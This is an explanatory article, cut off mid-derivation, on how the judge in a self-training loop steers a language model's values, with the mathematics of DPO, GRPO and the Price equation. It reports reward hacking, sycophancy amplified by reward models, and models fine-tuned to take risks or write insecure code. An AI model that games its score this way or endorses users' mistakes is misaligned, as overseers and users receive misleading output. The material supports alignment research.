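# How the Judge Sets the Direction of Value Change When a Model Trains on Its Own Answers

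## How a model is trained on its own judged answers

A self-training loop trains a language model on text the model wrote itself. In each round, the model writes several answers to every prompt in a set, and an evaluator scores the answers or chooses among them. A training step then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make answers like the favoured ones more probable. The adjusted model writes the answers for the next round. People pick the prompts and set up the evaluator, but after that the loop can run without anyone reading any of the answers.

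Developers turn to such loops because human feedback is slow and expensive, and because in some fields models are becoming hard for people to grade. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 methods for training a model on its own scored output. In 16 of them, the score comes wholly or partly from a model. The rest use a known correct answer, a check that a program runs, or a rule of thumb such as a majority vote among the model's own attempts. These are research methods, so the count is a poor guide to how much commercial training works this way.

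When training involves values, there are fewer ways to score an answer. A compiler can't check whether a model ought to prefer a safe bet to a risky one, so the score has to reflect a preference. The question is how far that preference determines which way the model's own dispositions shift.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a researcher wants to track a model's preference for risk. One training prompt offers a sure 50 dollars or a coin flip for 120, and asks which to take and why. A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, so four attempts at the same prompt will usually produce four different answers, some for the coin flip and some against. These answers form the prompt's candidate pool. The evaluator scores the pool, and the training step uses the scores to update the model. At the end of the round, the researcher gives the updated model gambles it never trained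 on and counts how often it takes the risk. These held-out prompts are needed because a model can memorise what to write about one coin flip and answer every other gamble as before.

Yang and colleagues divide the loop into three operations (generate, score, optimise). They explain that scoring is unavoidable because an answer the model has just written carries no label, so there is nothing to train on until something has judged whether the answer is good. They treat measurement as a separate layer. The loop runs just as smoothly without it, so a value could shift for many rounds without anyone noticing.

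Once the answers are scored, the developer must choose how to select among them. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with five prompts, four answers to each, and a score between 0 and 1 for every answer. Keeping the best answer to each prompt gives one answer per prompt. Keeping the best five answers overall gives two from the third prompt (scored 0.9 and 0.7) and none from the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. Under the second rule, the evaluator influences which subjects the model trains on as well as which answers, and this could matter a good deal when different prompts touch on different values.

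The code that accompanies Lambert's book pairs each of these runs with a control that keeps answers at random. If the scored run does no better than the random one, the evaluator is adding nothing useful. The same control would work for measuring changes in values. Training a model on its own output may change its risk-taking a little regardless of which answers the evaluator scores highly, so only the difference from random selection is due to the evaluator.

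### Three ways to use the scores

In Lambert's table, the four answers to the first prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The training method determines how these scores affect the model.

Fine-tuning on selected answers, also known as rejection sampling, keeps the answer that scored 0.7 and discards the others. Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to the kept answers by maximising the sum of log p(y | x) over those answers y and their prompts x, the same objective as in ordinary instruction tuning. The answer that scored 0.2 becomes less likely only because probabilities have to sum to one.

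Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs. Here the 0.7 answer could serve as the chosen one, y⁺, and the 0.2 answer as the rejected one, y⁻. Write p for the probabilities of the model in training and p₀ for those of a reference copy, typically the model as it stood when the round began. DPO computes

m = β [ log( p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺) ) − log( p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻) ) ]

and minimises −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) and the constant β governs how strongly the method holds the model to its reference copy. At the start the two copies are identical, m is 0, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the reference and the rejected answer loses it. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning optimiser, as Lambert notes, though someone or something still has to mark the better answer in each pair. The margin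 of victory disappears along the way. A pair that scored 0.7 and 0.2 trains the model exactly as it would have with scores of 0.7 and 0.69.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, keeps all four answers and weights each one. In the version that Oakland University's *GRPO*, an interactive teaching page, presents, the weight or "advantage" of an answer with score r is

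A = (r − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

For the four answers above, the mean is 0.425 and the standard deviation about 0.19, which gives advantages of roughly 1.43, −0.65, 0.39 and −1.17. The training step makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra network to estimate the expected score, while GRPO uses the group mean instead. An answer's advantage therefore depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. If the evaluator gives all four answers the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. If the scores differ only slightly, dividing by their small standard deviation makes the advantages as large as if the scores had differed widely.

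The form of the evaluator's output often determines which training method a developer uses. Yang and colleagues match a pass-or-fail filter with fine-tuning, a ranking with DPO, and a numerical score with PPO or GRPO. But the same self-generated text can be used with more than one method. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) trains two small Gemma 4 models only on self-generated data, and compares fine-tuning that imitates the generated answer with GRPO that rewards agreement with it. It evaluates the models on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, which measure ability, not values.

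### Reward models and judges

The evaluator in the table of scores is a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. If two answers get the scores r₁ and r₂, developers usually assume that a person would pick the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). This is the Bradley–Terry model, from the statistics of paired comparisons. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The reward model learns the preferences of whoever made the choices, and a developer who wants different preferences has to gather new comparisons and train again.

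A judge is an ordinary language model that receives instructions, a user's question and one or more answers, and writes a verdict. Lambert reproduces a widely used judge prompt from MT-Bench, an evaluation for chat models. Under this prompt, the judge must compare answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and must not favour an answer for its length or for coming first. The prompt contains nothing about risk or politics. A judge using it will still rank a bold answer against a cautious one, and that ranking has to come from whatever dispositions are already in its weights.

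A judge's instructions are easy to change, and one new sentence in the prompt may reverse a ranking without any training. Judges are also less consistent than a fixed scoring function. Yang and colleagues collect findings of judges that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and of judges that contradict themselves when they assess the same material twice. Such noise weakens the push on a value, while a consistent preference could move the model in the same direction round after round.

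### One set of weights, two judges

Researchers with modest hardware rarely retrain all of a model's weights. They train an adapter, a small set of added weights, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds nearly 16.8 million numbers. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two smaller matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the number in W. The model then uses W + BA in place of W, with BA multiplied by a scaling constant. Because W is unchanged, switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly.

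One copy of a model in memory can act as two different judges, depending on whether its adapter is on. With the current adapter on, the judge is the model in training, including any preferences the training has given it. This is a self-judge. With the adapter off, the judge is the model as it was before adapter training. This is a frozen judge, because it stays the same in every round. A researcher can also make a frozen judge by loading the adapter from an earlier round and keeping it fixed, which gives the judge that round's dispositions. Switching between these arrangements may take one line of code, and the statement that a model judged its own answers, without further detail, fits all three.

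Anyone who builds such a loop must choose the judge model, the instructions in the judge prompt, the adapter state if the judge and student share weights, and whether the judge changes between rounds. Judge prompts range from a simple request for the better answer to the written principles used in constitutional training. Self-rewarding language models score their own answers, so the judge changes along with the student.

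Both fixed and changing evaluators have known drawbacks. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) notes that much of the earlier work kept the teacher fixed for long stretches, which limited the student to what the teacher could check. The paper instead studies feedback that changes at every training step. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the shortage of good preference data gets worse as the student moves beyond the data a static reward model was trained on.

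### What counts as value drift

Value drift is a change in a target value over training, measured on prompts that the training did not use. The target value can be any disposition that someone has found a way to measure, and the measuring is most of the work. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, assembled 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. They had a model answer each question five times, and GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The averages give the model's value on a topic as three probabilities. Drift magnitude is a subtraction, done separately for each stance:

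M = v(later checkpoint) − v(earlier checkpoint).

They also record drift time, the fraction of training steps before a stance comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. When they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. When they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the neutral share moved by 0.01 and the support share rose by 0.15.

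GPT-4o is also a judge here, but it is used only for measurement, not for training. That separation is worth copying in a self-training loop, because a model trained to satisfy one judge will tend to look good to that judge. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications by hand and found 92 per cent agreement.

Bhatia and colleagues trained on fixed datasets rather than in a self-training loop, but one of their comparisons suggests that the evaluator is not the only influence on value drift. With the same preference data, the support share on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO, by 0.27 under SimPO (a relative of DPO) and by 0.01 under DPO itself, so the size of the drift depended on the training algorithm. They regard the shifts from this stage of training as small overall. They explain that the better and worse answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values, so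 the model has little difference in values to learn from.

Other changes, such as loss of diversity, can accompany value drift or be mistaken for it. If a model accepts half the gambles it is offered, and ten rounds later still accepts half but explains every choice in the same three sentences, its answers have become less varied but its risk preference hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which diversity fell even as correctness improved, and another in which political bias grew over successive rounds although the researchers kept model collapse, the severe form of this narrowing, under control.

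Falling quality is harder to separate from value change. A garbled answer takes no side, so a classifier may well count it as neutral and the damage can look like moderation. For similar reasons, Bhatia and colleagues ran standard ability tests on their fine-tuned models and found no decline. The word "drift" also has a related meaning that doesn't involve values. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) defines language drift as the expected KL divergence between a model's output and human language, where KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. This quantity can grow or shrink but is never negative, and it cannot show whether a model has become bolder or more timid.

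Training can also lead to reward hacking, where the score rises without the result its designers wanted. In the experiments of *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, which used majority votes as the reward, performance first improved and then suddenly collapsed as the model learned to exploit the reward. A milder version could occur with values. If a judge favours caution, the model might learn to open every reply with a phrase about careful thought while gambling exactly as before. The score would rise, as it would if the model had become more cautious, so only the held-out measurement of the target value can distinguish the two cases.

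To say whether training moved a model toward or away from a value, one must specify the value and how it is measured. The 0.38 rise in neutral answers about immigration was a move toward neutrality and away from taking a side. The direction can also differ between stages of training. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through its training and found that safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO.

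## Why the judge's preference sets the direction: the mathematics

Suppose a model accepts the coin flip in 30 per cent of its answers to a prompt. Training on scored answers will raise that share if the gambling answers tend to score higher than the cautious ones, and lower it if they tend to score lower. Covariance measures this tendency. It is the mean, across all answers, of the trait's deviation from its average multiplied by the score's deviation from its average. Training makes the trait more common if the covariance is positive and rarer if it is negative.

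That is close to common sense. Working through the mathematics gives the size of the shift and shows that a judge can mark a trait down on average and still make it more common.

### How scores reweight the answers

The cleanest derivation comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Their subject is sycophancy, the habit of endorsing what a user believes even when it is false, but their first theorems hold for any property of an answer that one can put a number on. They start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is a high average score without straying too far from the starting model. For each prompt, training should maximise

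E[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(p_new ‖ p_old),

where r(y) is the score of answer y, E takes the average over the new model's answers, and the KL term grows as the new model moves away from the old one. The constant β is the optimisation pressure. Raising it makes straying cheaper, so this β works in the opposite direction to the one in DPO. The best possible solution has a simple form:

p_new(y) = p_old(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z.

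An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Dividing by Z, the average of those factors under the old model, makes the new probabilities sum to one. An answer with zero probability under the old model stays at zero, however high the judge would score it.

Now let g(y) be the amount of the trait in an answer, and write w for the factor e^(βr). With all averages over the old model's answers, the new average of g is E[g·w] / Z. Subtract the old average, E[g], and use the fact that Z = E[w]:

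change in g = (E[g·w] − E[g]·E[w]) / Z = Cov(g, w) / Z.

Z is always positive, so the covariance alone determines the sign. Theorem 1 of the paper states this result, which holds exactly, at any pressure, for a model that reaches the optimum, though real training only approximates it.

Many traits are simply present or absent. If p is the share of the old model's answers that have the trait, m₁ the average of e^(βr) among those answers and m₀ the average among the rest, the theorem becomes

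change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when the answers split evenly, and shrinks towards zero as they become unanimous. If a model always takes the sure 50 dollars, a judge that prefers gambles has no gambling answers to select. Shapira and colleagues conclude that if a model is confident enough of a fact to give the same answer whatever the user believes, training has almost no sycophancy to amplify.

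### Three rounds under opposite judges

The two-group result is easiest to use in terms of odds, p / (1 − p). Under the reweighting, the new share with the trait is p·m₁ / Z and the new share without it is (1 − p)·m₀ / Z. Dividing one by the other removes Z:

new odds = old odds × m₁ / m₀.

Suppose β = 1 and the trait starts at a frequency of 0.30, so its starting odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429. One judge gives an extra point to every answer that has the trait and scores all answers equally otherwise. Then m₁ / m₀ = e, and each round multiplies the odds by about 2.718. An opposite judge takes a point away from every answer that has the trait, so each round divides the odds by about 2.718.

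| After round | Odds, judge adds 1 | Frequency | Odds, judge subtracts 1 | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.429 | 0.30 | 0.429 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.165 | 0.54 | 0.158 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 3.167 | 0.76 | 0.058 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 8.608 | 0.90 | 0.021 | 0.02 |

With the same model, prompts and training method, the final figure is 90 per cent under one judge and 2 per cent under the other. The change slows in both columns as the answers become more alike.

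In the table, the developer starts each round from the model that the previous round produced and measures the KL divergence from that model. The exponents then add up, so a small preference in the judge compounds, and three rounds at β = 1 give the same result as one round at β = 3. If the developer instead measured the divergence from the original model throughout, the optimum would be 0.54 in every round, and the second and third rounds would change nothing.

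Compounding also makes it unsafe to ignore a rare trait. If a trait starts at 1 per cent, the judge that adds a point raises it to only 2.7 per cent after one round, but to 17 per cent after three and 60 per cent after five. A real loop would be more erratic at the start, because 96 out of 100 pools of four answers would contain no example of the trait, and the model can't learn anything about it directly from those pools.

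### When the pressure is weak, and when it is not

Under weak pressure e^(βr) is nearly 1 + βr, and the theorem reduces to

change in g ≈ β · Cov(g, r).

The exponential is gone, and the covariance is now between the trait and the score itself. A trait that is either present or absent becomes more frequent when answers with it have a higher mean score than answers without it. Shapira and colleagues extend this to a set of prompts. If the covariance averaged over the prompts is positive, the trait's overall frequency rises for every β below some threshold.

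The covariance also equals agreement (a correlation) times spread (a standard deviation) times the standard deviation of the judge's scores. GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation, which leaves agreement times spread, the product researchers have used to forecast shifts in risk-taking. This division can't reverse the direction on any single prompt, but it magnifies small differences in score, which could change the sign of the average across prompts. Random noise in the scores adds nothing to the covariance on average, but it increases their standard deviation, so dividing by it weakens the push.

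Under strong pressure, a few extreme scores can dominate the exponential average. Suppose that every answer without the trait scores 1. Of the answers with the trait, nine in ten score 0 and one in ten scores 5. Their mean is 0.5, so on average the judge scores answers with the trait lower. At β = 0.2, m₁ is 1.17 and m₀ is 1.22, and the trait's share of answers falls from 0.30 to 0.29. At β = 1, the rare answers that score 5 dominate the average, so m₁ is 15.7 while m₀ is 2.7, and the trait's share rises from 0.30 to 0.71.

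Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, and the scores they plot from real reward models do differ in skew between answers that endorse a user's mistake and answers that correct it. They treat β as a setting for a single training run, but in a loop the pressure accumulates, so the reversal can come late. With the scores above and a gentle β of 0.2 in each round, the trait is at 0.29 after one round, 0.32 after two and 0.71 after five, even though the judge stays the same. Extrapolating from the first round would give the wrong direction. "The judge's preference" is therefore slightly ambiguous, because it means the difference in mean scores under weak pressure but something closer to which kind of answer gets the very best scores when the pressure is strong.

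### Keeping the best of N

Rejection sampling has its own version of the theorem. Draw N answers, keep the one with the highest score, and let U(y) be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than y. If no two answers tie, then

change in g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

This formula uses only the answers' ranks, so the margin by which an answer wins has no effect. As N grows, the power N − 1 shifts weight toward the top ranks, much as β does in the exponential. The paper analyses best-of-N as a way to choose which answer to show a user. In a self-training loop, a model that learned to imitate the kept answers perfectly would start the next round with this same distribution.

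The two-valued judges from the table do produce ties, but we can calculate the probabilities directly. Suppose the trait starts at 0.30. Under the judge that adds a point, the best of four answers has the trait unless all four lack it, so the probability is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76. Under the judge that subtracts a point, the best answer has the trait only if all four do, so the probability is 0.3⁴, or about 0.01. The reversal also occurs with the scores of 0, 1 and 5 from above. The best of four has the trait 12 per cent of the time, down sharply from 30 per cent, while the best of 32 has it 62 per cent of the time.

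### Reward models that favour the user's mistake

This matters for sycophancy because reward models sometimes score an answer that endorses a user's error above one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a user's error. In one format, the user suggests a wrong answer, as in "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In the other, the user disputes the model's first reply and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This happened slightly more often when the user disputed the reply than when the user suggested an answer.

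On most prompts, then, the reward models gave truthful answers the higher mean score. To test whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction of selection, the researchers split the prompts by which side had the higher mean and ran best-of-N selection with increasing N on answers from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. With the same reward model and language model, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where endorsement scored higher and fell on the others. The researchers had measured the gaps on answers from a different model, so the split was a real prediction of the direction. But best-of-N doesn't change the weights, so the experiment tests selection but not what a model learns from it.

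The version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned version over the full set of prompts. This can happen even if the judge favors sycophantic answers on only a minority of prompts, because a prompt contributes more to the overall change when the judge's preference is stronger and the model's answers are more divided.

A reward model can learn such a tilt only from pairs that set an endorsement against a correction. Shapira and colleagues show that, if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the tilt depends on the average log-odds of choosing the endorsement in those pairs. This can differ from a simple majority, because a few endorsements that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many mild preferences for endorsement. Suppose that people pick the endorsement 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1 per cent of the time in the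 tenth. They prefer endorsement in most pairs and in 54 per cent of all choices, yet the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model learns to favour correction. The researchers conjecture that the tilt toward endorsement is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because raters who share the mistake will reward it. They have not tested this, though user ratings did play a part in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

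The same algebra yields a repair. Subtract a penalty λ from the score of every answer that endorses the false belief, where

λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)).

In the three-round example, λ is 1, the same as the bonus the judge added. In the example with rare high scores, λ is zero at β = 0.2 and 1.76 at β = 1, so a penalty tuned at one value of β can be wrong at another. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty gives the model closest to what uncorrected training would have produced. The proof doesn't depend on the trait being sycophancy. Without the "max", the penalty would keep a value such as risk-taking at its starting level whichever direction the judge favored.

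The trait is hard to recognise because endorsement can lie in an answer's framing or in what it leaves out, and a model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of compute, so the researchers derive a version with one λ for all prompts. They didn't train a model with either version, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a signal for agreement made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

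### The Price equation

The theorem above assumes that training reaches its optimum. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) drops that assumption and considers only how probabilities changed between two checkpoints. Let s(y) be the trait score of an answer y, and let ω(y) be the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before, so an answer that became twice as likely has ω = 2. The average of ω over the old model's answers is 1, because probabilities sum to 1 both before and after the update.

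The researchers allow for the possibility that the trait score of a given answer changes too, by an amount Δs. The trait's average level after the update is E[ω(s + Δs)], again averaging over the old model's answers. Subtract the old level, E[s]:

change in trait level = E[ω·s] − E[s] + E[ω·Δs] = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs].

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. The covariance is the selection term, which measures the change that comes from changes in how likely each answer is. The remaining transmission term measures the change that comes from the same answer receiving a different trait score. If training reaches the optimum, ω equals e^(βr) / Z, and the selection term becomes the theorem of Shapira and colleagues.

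The transmission term is zero for a trait measured from the text, because a reply that recommends the coin flip does so whichever checkpoint wrote it. The term matters when researchers measure a trait inside the model, such as activity along a direction in its internal states, because an update can change the internal state that accompanies the same sentence. It would also matter if the model in training graded its own risk-taking, because its grading standard could shift between rounds and the shift would look like a change in behaviour.

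### Traits that nobody rewarded

The selection term does not depend on what the evaluator was meant to reward. A trait becomes more common if it merely tends to appear in the answers that training favours. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, and compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness, which also developed floppy ears and spotted coats within a few generations. Unlike reward hacking, hitchhiking does not require a flaw in the reward. A judge told to consider only accuracy and depth could make a model more cautious if the model's accurate, in-depth answers also happen to be its cautious ones.

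The researchers first tested this on a policy small enough to compute exactly, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward. Every answer also either had or lacked a trait, and the researchers varied how common the trait was among high-quality answers. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated, although the reward rule never changed. The Price equation matched the curves, which was guaranteed because the equation is exact and the researchers could enumerate every answer. The more informative result is that GRPO moved the trait in the direction of its correlation with quality even though it doesn't compute the ideal exponential reweighting.

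Their language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters. The model answered arithmetic questions with four options, and except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of them. The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question, and the researchers repeated each condition three times. To measure sycophancy, they asked the model a fixed set of 512 questions with two different wrong hints and checked whether its answers changed to follow the hint.

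Models trained on hints that were correct at least 50 per cent of the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Models in the 10 per cent, 25 per cent and no-hint conditions ended up ignoring wrong hints. The running total of Price estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

A rough calculation accounts for the observed break between the 25 and 50 per cent conditions. When the hint is right, answers that follow it earn 1 and the others earn 0. When it is wrong, answers that follow it earn 0 and the others earn q on average, where q is the chance that an answer other than the hinted one is correct. If hints are right with probability h, and the model follows good and bad hints equally often, following earns h − (1 − h)q more on average than not following. A model that guesses among the remaining three options has q = 1/3, so following earns more once h exceeds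 0.25. A model that always gets the sum right when it ignores a bad hint has q = 1, which raises the threshold to 0.5.

This complicates the claim that the judge sets the direction. Every run used the same, entirely accurate evaluator, yet sycophancy took over in only some of them. An evaluator's effect on a value depends on the prompts and on the model's answers to them. Whether a judge pushes towards risk or away from it therefore depends on the candidate pool as well as the judge.

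### Separating the pressures

A covariance also doesn't identify the cause of a change. Endorsing answers might become more common because the judge favors endorsement, or because they happen to be longer and the judge favors length. The selection term could be the same in both cases, but a developer would fix the first by changing how the judge treats endorsement and the second by controlling for length.

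Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers quantify those pressures with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which they tested on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They aim to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause. Apollo Research also argues that quantitative measurements would give researchers a shared basis for testing their current, mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread. For self-training, this would mean asking which features of an answer carry the judge's influence on a value, as well as whether the value rose.

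### What one can know before training

The Price equation is an identity that follows from the definition of an average, so it holds for any update, even one that changes the weights at random. Its close fit to the hint experiment therefore shows that the researchers sampled enough answers and computed the ratios properly, but it can't show that the reward caused the change. Because ω compares the model before and after an update, nobody can compute it until the update has happened. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes rather than forecasting them.

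A forecast has to replace ω with something available beforehand, and the natural substitute is the judge's score on answers the current model has already written. Soubki and colleagues have some evidence that this works inside a model. They chose 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base by their initial correlation with reward, then tracked them through 20 GRPO updates on grade-school mathematics problems. To keep transmission at zero, they trained only layers above the one they were measuring. Features that began with a positive correlation generally became more active and those with a negative one less active, while the controls mostly stayed near their starting levels. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of change fairly well, but it was a poor guide to the amount, since the features levelled off after three to five updates while the model kept getting better at the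 problems.

Value drift concerns prompts that training did not use, so even a perfect forecast on the training prompts would not be enough to predict it. The theorem of Shapira and colleagues treats each prompt separately, as though the model kept an independent list of probabilities for every question. In that idealised model, training on a coin flip for 120 dollars would have no effect on a question about pensions. Real models use the same weights for both questions, and the theorem does not cover what carries over from one to the other. One can apply the Price equation to held-out prompts, as in the hint experiment, but there ω already includes the effect of generalization and does not explain it. The held-out questions in that experiment were also arithmetic, in the same format as the training questions.

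Theories that cover new situations have to assume something about how learning spreads. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents an economic model in which a trainer prescribes actions in some situations, and the learner then adopts a new bias and acts on it everywhere else. The learner picks a bias that balances its original preferences against its new ones. Under these assumptions, the best training overcorrects, prescribing more than the trainer wants so that the right amount carries over. If the learner could adopt any bias, the benefit from generalization would vanish, and the trainer would do best to consider each trained situation separately. The best training therefore depends on which biases a learner can form, and nobody has a list of these for language models.

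The variety of training prompts may also matter. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model of when training favours reasoning about the reward itself, leads to the hypothesis that more diverse training makes such reasoning more likely, even if it starts out very rare. A disposition that raises the score on every kind of prompt would gain from all of them, unlike a habit that raises it on only one kind. Experiments are at an early stage. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments because, they write, the field lacks a principled understanding of how an agent's training history shapes its behaviour in new environments.

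## Risk-taking and insecure code under different judges

The most direct test of the judge's influence is a small study from July 2026, which a single researcher did in five weeks for a course project. The researcher gave language models a known value, then put them through self-training loops with different judges. The aim was to predict from first-round measurements where the value would end up several rounds later.

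### Two installed values

The researcher fine-tuned copies of two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B (about 4 billion and 7 billion parameters), to seek risk or to generate insecure code. Betley and colleagues introduced both traits in 2025 to test whether a model can describe a habit it acquired in training. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports using LoRA adapters to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to make risky choices and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write insecure code. A model trained on insecure code might, for example, learn to write C programs that leak memory on purpose.

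An advantage of installing a value is that the researcher knows it is there. But a value installed by brief fine-tuning may be easier to change than one the model picked up over its whole training, so the speed of change in these runs may be a poor guide to how fast other values would change.

For the gambling models, the value is the share of answers to held-out prompts that pick the risky gamble. For the code models, the researcher asked each model three fixed questions about its own coding habits, and the frozen base model scored how insecure the answers were from 0 to 1.

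The second measure is therefore a self-description, and a model could learn to describe its habits more modestly while still writing equally unsafe programs. There is some reason to trust such descriptions. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become harmful through fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful, and the descriptions shifted back after further training realigned them. But the shifts were weaker and less consistent in models trained on code than in those trained on trivia, and the code models often gave random or irrelevant output, such as coding instructions, so the insecure-code results are the weaker half of the evidence.

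The gambling measure is better because it records choices, although the choices are hypothetical. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes risk-taking as the disposition for which earlier work most consistently failed to link models' self-reports to their behaviour. In one experiment it cites, persona prompts changed models' ratings of their own self-regulation but not their risk-taking on the Columbia Card Task, a game in which players turn over cards to win points and can lose points for a bad one. In people, different behavioural tests of risk-taking correlate only weakly with one another, so a model that has learned to accept more coin-flip bets won't necessarily take more risks with a budget.

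### Keeping two answers out of six

In each round, the model writes six candidate answers to every training prompt. The judge compares each candidate with an alternative answer to the same prompt and keeps the two candidates it prefers. The researcher then fine-tunes the model on the kept answers and measures the value on the held-out prompts.

The judge compares every candidate with the same alternative, and a bad choice of alternative could weaken the selection even if the judge's preferences don't change. Suppose the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and two candidates have strengths of 1 and 2. Against an alternative of strength 1.5, they win with probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62. Against a much weaker alternative of strength −4, they win with probabilities of 0.993 and 0.998, so a little noise in the judge's scores would be enough to reverse their order.

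The researcher varied the source of the alternatives, the source of the candidates and the judge. One judge was the base model, which has the student's weights from before it acquired the value. In a loop built on an adapter, switching the adapter off produces the same kind of judge. Another judge was a "min-risk oracle", a fixed rule that always picks the less risky answer. Because the rule doesn't depend on style, length or quality of reasoning, it isolates the effect of selecting on the value itself.

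### From spread and agreement to a forecast

The forecast uses two of the quantities from the covariance formula: spread (a standard deviation), which shows how much the six answers in a pool differ on the target value, and agreement (a correlation), which shows how far the judge's preferences line up with it. The researcher calculated both within each pool and took the mean across all the prompts in a round. The first step predicts what the judge will keep:

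mean of kept answers − mean of pool ≈ spread × agreement.

The second step predicts what training on them will do:

next value ≈ mean of kept answers.

Suppose a model gives six answers to each of ten gambling prompts. On six of the prompts, three answers favor the gamble and three oppose it. On one prompt all six answers favor the gamble, and on the remaining three prompts none do. The pool mean is (6 × 0.5 + 1) / 10 = 0.40. The spread is 0.5 for an evenly split pool and zero for a unanimous one, so the average spread is 6 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.30.

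Suppose the judge's agreement with risk is +0.5 on the split prompts, which corresponds to keeping three gambling answers for every cautious one. The forecast difference is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the next value should be 0.55. If the agreement is −0.5, the difference is −0.15 and the next value should be 0.25. The two cases have the same model and candidate answers and differ only in the sign of the judge's agreement.

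The four unanimous pools contribute nothing to either result. Their answers go into the training data, but the share of gambling answers stays the same whichever two the judge keeps.

### Why the product needs no extra multiplier

Spread times agreement leaves out how selective the judge is. If it kept all six answers, the kept mean would equal the pool mean whatever the agreement. The full expression has a third factor:

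mean of kept answers − mean of pool ≈ selection factor × agreement × spread.

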